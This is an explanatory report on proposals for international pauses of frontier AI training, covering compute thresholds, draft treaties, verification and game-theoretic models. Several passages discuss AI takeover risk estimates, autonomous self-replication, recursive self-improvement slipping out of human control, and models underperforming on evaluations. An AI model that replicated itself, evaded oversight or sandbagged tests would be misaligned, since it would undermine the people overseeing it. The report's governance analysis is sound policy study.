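# International pauses on frontier AI training and the case for a CERN for AI

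## What a training pause would stop, and who it would bind

An international pause on frontier AI training would be an agreement among countries to temporarily stop making AI models more powerful than a stated level. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can produce them. Supporters of a pause want to give safety research and regulation time to catch up. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter. It asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months, but they carried on. By September 2026 some leaders of AI companies were also asking for a slowdown. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA, in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), cited an expert who thought a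 slowdown could be harder to arrange than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. A related proposal would have countries do some advanced AI research together, in an institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that start out random and are adjusted by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. Over trillions of tokens the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but at this stage it still only predicts text.

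Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and sets it tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, adjusting its parameters to make successful responses more likely. Running the finished model is called inference, which includes every chatbot reply and every step an AI agent takes on a long job.

Governments could try to restrict training, post-training or inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on each as separate capacities that a government may or may not need, with computing power as the main point at which to intervene. Most pause proposals begin with large training runs, largely for practical reasons. A training run is the computation that produces a model's abilities, and a large one uses an enormous number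 of specialised chips for weeks. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading machine of March 2025, Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed some 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Few organisations can afford such a machine, and it is hard to hide. Inference is easier to spread over many smaller sites.

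A training pause can prevent a dangerous model from being built, and so from being stolen, leaked or misused, but it does nothing about one that already exists. Barnett and colleagues point out that once such a model exists, governments would have to concentrate on inference.

### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation that a run uses. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication, and for pretraining a short formula gives a good estimate:

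training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two passes through the model. Predicting a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer has 100,000 chips and each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they deliver 4 × 10^19 a second, and the run takes 3 million seconds, about 35 days. Pilz and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus at 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second, which is 10^15 per chip, so the example assumes that chips achieve 40 percent of their advertised speed. They lose the rest largely while waiting for data from memory or from each other. With all of Colossus,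 at the same efficiency, the run would take about 17 days.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the run in the example is nearly six times larger. It is also about 35 times larger than the run behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024 (3.4 × 10^24), and about a quarter the size of the run behind xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI labels speculative). Epoch AI has no estimate for many of the leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Regulating by FLOP would require numbers that developers now mostly keep private.

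The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is only some of the total. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. With the smaller figure, Epoch AI's estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 36 trillion training tokens. Using all 235 billion would overstate the compute more than tenfold. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it understates the total for a developer who uses a lot of compute in later training.

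The drafters of an agreement can use such arithmetic to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run is forbidden. However, better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### Pauses, moratoria and pacing

The word "pause" covers several arrangements that would work differently. A fixed-term pause, which ends on a set date, is easy to state and agree on, but companies could keep building faster supercomputers while it lasts. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. If that rate continued through a six-month pause, the largest machine at the end would be about 1.6 times as fast as the largest at the start, and the first training run afterwards could be a bigger jump than the one the pause had postponed.

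Under a triggered pause, developers continue training until a test shows that a model has a specified ability, and then stop. Barnett and colleagues give the example of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps itself running without human help. A triggered pause restricts developers little until the danger appears, but it depends entirely on the test and on whoever sets the threshold. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, wrote in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set such thresholds, but that each chooses its own and shifts it as competition intensifies.

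A moratorium is a stop that a law or treaty imposes, either with no end date or with conditions for ending it. The halt Barnett and colleagues have in mind is close to a moratorium. It would stop the advance of AI capabilities worldwide, and governments could reverse it once they were assured of safety.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for it in a September 2026 essay. According to Miailhe, the proposal includes outside evaluators working inside the companies, capability thresholds, and a path to shared standards. Pacing would restrict companies less than a stop would, but it may be harder to check. An inspector can in principle establish whether a forbidden run took place, while judging whether progress has been slowed requires guessing how fast it would otherwise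 have been.

Whichever form countries choose, they have to settle both verification and enforcement. Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, for example by tracking chips and inspecting data centres. Enforcement means acting against a party that breaks it, such as by cutting off its supply of chips. If there were no penalties, honest parties that discovered a breach could do little except start training again. Penalties also depend on good inspections, because otherwise the parties might punish the wrong country or nobody. Miailhe asks for both verification and enforcement, starting with verification against covert development and adding an international enforcement body later.

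### Who could train a frontier model in late 2026

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In China they are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Chinese ranking changes quickly, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of leading developers there, compared with three in the United States. A treaty that named companies would therefore be out of date almost immediately, and Beijing would have to restrain a whole industry.

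How far the Chinese models lag depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 they trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found in mid-2026 that the best Chinese ones matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A small difference in score can still take months to make up, so the lag in months is more useful when considering a pause.

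The gap then seems to have widened again. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and The Korea Times reported that it had fallen to ninth by September. In late November the same index, after a change in method, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model 47. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at up to nine months and blamed tighter control of rented chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lead of six to nine months is short compared with the pauses under discussion. If American companies alone stopped for half a year and Chinese progress continued at its usual pace, the American companies would lose most of their lead.

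The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China but leads by only about six and a half months, the Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The think tank names distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, as a key reason the lead is so small. China rejects the American accusation that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. If the think tank is right, Chinese progress would also slow when American models stopped improving, and the United States would lose less by stopping alone than the raw gap suggests.

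Figures in circulation put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Miailhe uses them without naming a source. The first two come from Pilz and colleagues, who collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and added up their performance by country. A Federal Reserve note by Haag (2025), *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, gives slightly updated, unrounded versions of all three. Both counts cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues still think the national split is broadly representative, but Haag calls the indicators for China unreliable.

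Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* pages have since used customs records and production data to estimate where chips ended up, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates who bought them.

| What the estimate counts | Data to | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | – |
| Known AI supercomputers, by location (Haag) | July 2025 | 74% | 14% | 4.8% |
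| Computing power supplied since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | – |
| Computing power of leading chips, by owner (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | – | just over 5% | – |

The lowest figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as the standard unit) through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented capacity and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but only to within a factor of ten. Inspectors trying to account for every large stock of chips would start with a very poor inventory.

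Private companies own most of the machines. They held about 80 percent of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies would therefore have to carry out any pause that governments signed. The United States and China have jurisdiction over most of these companies, which is why nearly every proposal depends on the two of them.

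### When AI systems do the research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Part of this loop already exists, though people still direct the work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if systems could build their successors entirely on their own, the risk of humans losing control of them might rise, and any flaw in how people secure, monitor and shape them would matter much more.

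Opinions differ on how near this is. Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, reported Anthropic's claim that the point may be close, and the doubts about it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, holds that systems built on language models will never rival human intelligence, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. He may be right, but such systems could still accelerate research by speeding up programming and experiments. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* goes too far in predicting that innovation will take seconds instead of months. Software changes might come that fast, but a new pretraining run of the size worked out above would still occupy 100,000 chips for 35 days, however quickly an AI system had designed it.

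Even a moderate acceleration in AI research would matter to governments, because legislatures and treaty conferences take years to act. Automated research also runs on inference, so a pause that covered only training would let it continue. Barnett and colleagues list uncontrolled automated research among the reasons for restricting inference. A lead is also worth more if the leader can use its models to extend it. In a text on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation. It also says that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree.

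A training pause poses a collective action problem. Every developer and government might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, but each gains most by continuing while the others stop and loses most by stopping alone. Unless each can trust that the others have stopped, they all keep racing.

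## What the pause proposals would forbid

The pause proposals that campaigners and researchers have published since 2023 differ in what would trigger a pause, which activities it would cover, how long it would last, what would end it and who would enforce it. The earliest, a short open letter, left most of these points unspecified.

### The open letter of March 2023

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. They wanted the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The laboratories would use the pause to agree on shared safety rules. If the companies did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would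 verify the pause.

The limit was hard to apply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so competitors could not tell in advance whether a planned run would use more. The signatories did not name a test of ability either, and a developer can only test a model after doing at least part of the training. The signatories were also unclear about when the pause should end. They asked for at least six months, but also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If the pause was meant to last until then, it could have gone on for years.

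Critics objected to the letter for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study the social effects of language models said it focused on hypothetical future dangers and neglected harm that companies were already causing. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that only governments could stop every team from scaling up, and that halting a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs.

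The developers carried on, and no government stepped in. Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a pause, then announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

In September 2023, *Coordinated pausing* proposed a pause that would begin only when someone found a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

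Their scheme has five steps. Developers or outside evaluators first test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds, and the procedure starts again each time a model fails.

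Besides pausing training, developers would hold back the release of the failed model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research so that others could not quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that developers should stop doing the research. They also want participating companies not to release the parameters of frontier models at all, because nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded.

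"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a pause, which differ in what makes a developer comply. The loosest is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, whose contracts let it warn every client when one client's model fails a safety test. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Only the legal version would bind a developer that didn't want to take part, but a national law would not reach developers abroad.

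Like any triggered pause, the scheme restricts developers little until a danger appears. A company also loses less by finding one, because its rivals would have to stop too. But those rivals would then have every reason to dispute the result or argue that their own models are not similar. Alaga and Schuett leave both the danger threshold and the meaning of "similar" to later research, noting that models could be similar in architecture, size, training data or compute. A company halfway through an expensive run would contest each of these. In the voluntary version, a developer that runs no tests never triggers a pause, although it might face public pressure to join one that another developer started.

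Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support for the principle, but respondents did not have to agree on what counted as sufficiently dangerous. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they make or sell. A joint pause could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that sending the warnings through a third party might avoid some of this difficulty.

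### The draft treaty

In October 2025, campaigners again called for a general ban. More than 800 public figures and AI experts signed a statement against building AI that surpasses human intelligence, citing risks ranging from mass unemployment to extinction, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Tens of thousands of people later added their names. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement set no compute limit and named no enforcer. A company could accept it and still carry out every training run it had planned, since nobody can tell beforehand which run would produce a superintelligence.

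The following month, researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. In the 2026 conference version, they say the treaty describes what the prohibition in the October statement could look like in practice. Some of them also wrote the study of technical requirements for a halt discussed above, and the treaty turns that kind of halt into legal articles.

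Scher and colleagues base their case for a halt on the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody can read a trained model's parameters well enough to say why the model acts as it does, or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence, which could disempower or kill everyone. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades.

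The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Unauthorised training above the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the system and propose changes to the limits, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change a limit for 30 days. This structure gives both powers a reason to join, but surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so either country could block one at its own sites. To partly compensate, both countries would also verify compliance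 independently through their own intelligence services.

**Training limits.** The treaty sorts training runs by compute. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100 chips would take to reach each limit if they ran at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, which is optimistic.

| Limit | What the treaty requires above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
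| 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Ban | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 2 years |

Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Above that limit but below the banned level, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its training data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be physically present and approve the run in writing before it began.

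The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, far below the present frontier. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times that much compute, GPT-4 used about 21 times as much, and the trillion-parameter run worked out earlier would use 120 times as much. By the same formula, a developer could train a 70-billion-parameter model on at most about 2.4 trillion tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2 on nearly that many in 2023. The treaty would therefore limit new general models to roughly the training compute of a good open model from that year, though newer methods would produce better models with the same compute.

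Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because they do not know how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same compute. They set a separate limit for older models because, by their count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are freely available, so governments cannot recall them, but they could stop anyone with a large cluster from improving them much. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses that need further study.

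Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if their owners had networked them to work on the same job or joined them by very fast connections. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters.

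The table shows why the limit is 16 chips. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach the monitored range in a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach the level at which training is banned. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach that level in less than three hours. Existing data centres would therefore need constant supervision, and Scher and colleagues propose using inspectors, cameras, and power and network measurements. They considered a lower limit, such as eight chips, but smaller clusters are much harder to find. With a limit of 16, someone might still link many small clusters over ordinary internet connections, which is one reason the treaty also restricts research.

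The treaty would restrict research on training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training across scattered sites, better ways of making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. An international office would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Scientists could pursue controlled research under monitoring, but no one could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. Each country would have to set penalties severe enough to deter its own researchers. Inspectors could interview people who used to work in the field and keep track of where they were employed.

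Under the treaty, people could still use existing AI models in monitored data centres, and companies could still own the chips. The treaty would encourage continued work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks. The technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, including safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and could let some of them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each one to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring would preserve more of the benefits than stopping chip production altogether, as others have proposed.

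**Enforcement.** Countries would begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, a member could sabotage an AI project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a data centre by military force. It could act against members and non-members, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Any such action would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone, and the council would review it. Scher and colleagues base these powers on the right of self-defence, which they interpret as covering pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Countries that have refused to sign the treaty are unlikely to accept that interpretation.

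The treaty has no end date. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of solving its problems over several years, experts agreed that its methods worked on superintelligence, and there were strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Countries might also want a jointly monitored AI project in place first. Under the treaty itself, the two founding members can change the rules by consensus, so either could keep the halt in force against the other's wishes.

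A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and most important chip-making equipment or make them unusable. It would also remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might strongly deter a small country. They look much weaker against the United States or China, because the remaining members would have to take chips from a nuclear power that refused to give them up.

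### The case against the treaty, and the replies

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the alternative more dangerous. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand probably would not, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether a plan with smaller drawbacks would work.

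The restrictions on research are the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would fail in three ways. First, better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, so after two years a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what used to take nine times as much. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor home computers. Second, progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone could find a different way of building AI that needed few chips.

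This reply shows that a compute limit without research limits would weaken over time, but not that governments could draw the research limits sensibly. There are at least two reasons to doubt that they could. The first is possible damage outside AI. Scher and colleagues hope this would be negligible, but they would restrict advances in making AI chips, and they acknowledge that some of the same manufacturing processes are also used for smartphones. They estimate that the main hardware companies employ around a million people. The second is a constitutional problem in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules violate freedom of speech. A ban on publishing or teaching certain mathematics and computer science would raise the question again.

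The treaty also depends on alignment research to end the halt, but much of that research involves training models and studying how training changes them, and some of its results would make models more capable. If the office is strict, it might block the research that the halt was supposed to make time for, but leniency might let capability research continue under the label of alignment. The exemption for safety evaluations helps with testing finished models but covers only part of alignment research.

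Other critics ask why governments should not wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that no one can forecast when a dangerous capability will appear, and that a late halt would have to cover inference as well as training. By then, more chips will have spread around the world, and governments may have built secret data centres. The argument is good, but it also counts against their own draft. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so their draft left inference mostly unrestricted. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. If the companies are right, a treaty signed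 now would need much stricter control of inference than the 2025 draft.

Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders could always end the pause early. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble, because systems too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy.

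Some also fear that a government able to track chips, supervise training and monitor researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk and compare it with the present course, in which perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see new surveillance powers with no comparable danger to justify them.

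Some would say the treaty is too lenient because it doesn't destroy the chips. A country that broke the treaty could use them almost immediately, whereas it might need a decade to rebuild if governments had destroyed both the chips and the factories. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep benefiting from existing AI, and they rely on inspection and the threat of force to prevent a breach. They thought neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 for such a treaty, so they also describe a gradual route that begins with declarations, hotlines and shared information about large data centres.

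### A national first step

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, set out four options for what the United States could do before any treaty existed. *How to pace the US frontier* responds to the employees' statement, whose signatories wanted the government to help develop tools for slowing down but did not ask for a pause. The group's researchers wrote the options in under a week and describe them as tentative.

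The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, which the AI Futures Project treats as a stopgap. The government could order companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which would leave none for training. This could start almost immediately, and the companies would keep earning money. But they could still prepare for the end of the pause by stockpiling training data and making their models cheaper to run.

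A more lasting rule would divide up each company's compute. At least 70 percent might go to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its own models would then also help its competitors. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated training data or train on their customers' data, since they could otherwise use the customer share to improve their models.

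How much this would slow a company depends on how many chips it has. A company with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for capability work, so the run that takes 35 days on all of them would take almost two years. A company with a million chips would have 50,000 left and could finish the same run in about ten weeks. A fixed percentage becomes less restrictive as companies buy more hardware. The AI Futures Project wants the government to regularly measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the percentages, which would correct for this if the measurements were good. Companies might try to make their models underperform on the tests, though the researchers think auditors could probably detect it.

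Instead of dividing compute, the government could forbid companies to use a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress most when AI systems were doing most of the research, which is when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time would be most valuable. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up research might accept the rule more readily, because they would expect it to have little effect. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

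The researchers would prefer a limit on risk, if the government could implement it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a set level. A company could continue at full speed when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient.

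The example limit on takeover risk is an average of about 1 percent per company per month. It assumes a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover at full speed, which regulation could reduce to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three companies and independent risks, the chance of avoiding a takeover in one month is 0.99^3, or about 97 percent. Over 18 months the total risk comes to about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent target. If the slowdown stretched the same period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would permit a total risk of almost 60 percent, so regulators would have to tighten the limit as the slowdown lengthened. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody can currently estimate takeover risk with anything like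 that precision, so much would depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies or a hostile government could pressure.

China could still use a unilateral American pause to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months. The AI Futures Project expects about a year, because it assumes Chinese progress would slow without new American models and algorithms to learn from. It also argues that American companies could use the time to improve their security, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the models. Both estimates are educated guesses, but under either one, a national pause could be a first step and would provide far less time than an international agreement.

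The group would start aggressive pacing no later than when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but agree on immediate trials, such as requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to safety.

### The moratorium call of September 2026

Musk and Altman publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026, as The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reported. Human rights and digital rights groups then went much further and called for a global moratorium. More than 60 organisations and individuals joined the appeal, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026)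 includes the full text, dated 29 September.

The signatories want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once and to begin negotiating a binding agreement. They also want companies to stop deploying these models and investors to stop funding them. They put present harms, including fraud, surveillance, AI weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs, alongside the risk of extinction, which the 2023 letter did not do. They do not trust voluntary promises because, in their account, companies have gone back to accelerating after each warning.

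The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. That could include models that hundreds of millions of people already use. A halt to deployment would then shut down services that the MIRI treaty would leave running, but the signatories offer no compute limit or test for determining which services those are. Five days earlier, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) made a narrower appeal, asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

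The moratorium would end when five conditions were met: independent certification of models before release, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, legal liability for companies and their executives, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict rules for critical sectors such as health and finance. Governments could meet many of these conditions by passing laws and setting up regulators. Certification is harder because it must include effective ways to contain a model and shut it down, and regulators would first need international standards for judging those methods. The moratorium could still end much sooner than one that waited for scientists to solve alignment.

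The proposals would treat the 35-day run described earlier differently. The MIRI treaty would forbid it, and the 2023 letter would have delayed it by at least six months. Under coordinated pausing, a company could go ahead with the run unless a similar model had failed a test, and under the compute shares it could go ahead slowly. The October 2025 statement would stop the run only if someone expected it to produce a superintelligence. Under the 2026 moratorium call, a regulator would have to decide before training whether the model could cause severe harm.

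| Proposal | What sets off the stop | What it covers | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nothing further; immediate | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Companies, or governments if they refuse |
| Coordinated pausing, Alaga and Schuett, September 2023 | A model fails a safety test | Work on that model and similar ones, their release, related publications | Models meet safety thresholds | Public pressure, contracts, an auditor or the law |
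| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nothing further; immediate | Development of superintelligence | Scientific agreement and public support | Not specified |
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Treaty takes effect | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters, some research | No date; suggested conditions include proven alignment methods | United States, China and other members |
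| US options, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Government decision, at the latest when AI automates software engineering | All frontier training, or a share of compute, or research use of new models, or risk above a cap | No fixed end; regulators adjust the limits | US government, with outside auditors |
| Moratorium call, September 2026 | Nothing further; immediate | Development, financing, deployment and sale | Five conditions | Governments and independent regulators |

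## Competition and enforcement: what strategic models show

Opponents of a pause often argue that if one country or company stops, a rival will carry on and win. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes this. Whether the argument holds depends on what each side expects to gain by winning, how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and how soon it would notice a rival cheating. Economists and strategists have built mathematical models of how these factors affect the choice between racing and stopping.

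### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, each country prefers to stop if it is sure the other will too, and races only if it doubts this.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The table compares their illustrative payoffs with those of a typical prisoner's dilemma.

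| | Both stop | Race while the other stops | Both race | Stop while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A country that broke a joint pause would raise its payoff from 3 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma but cut it from 10 to 2 in the stag hunt. A joint race is stable in both games, because if one country stopped alone, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The stag hunt has a second equilibrium, the joint pause.

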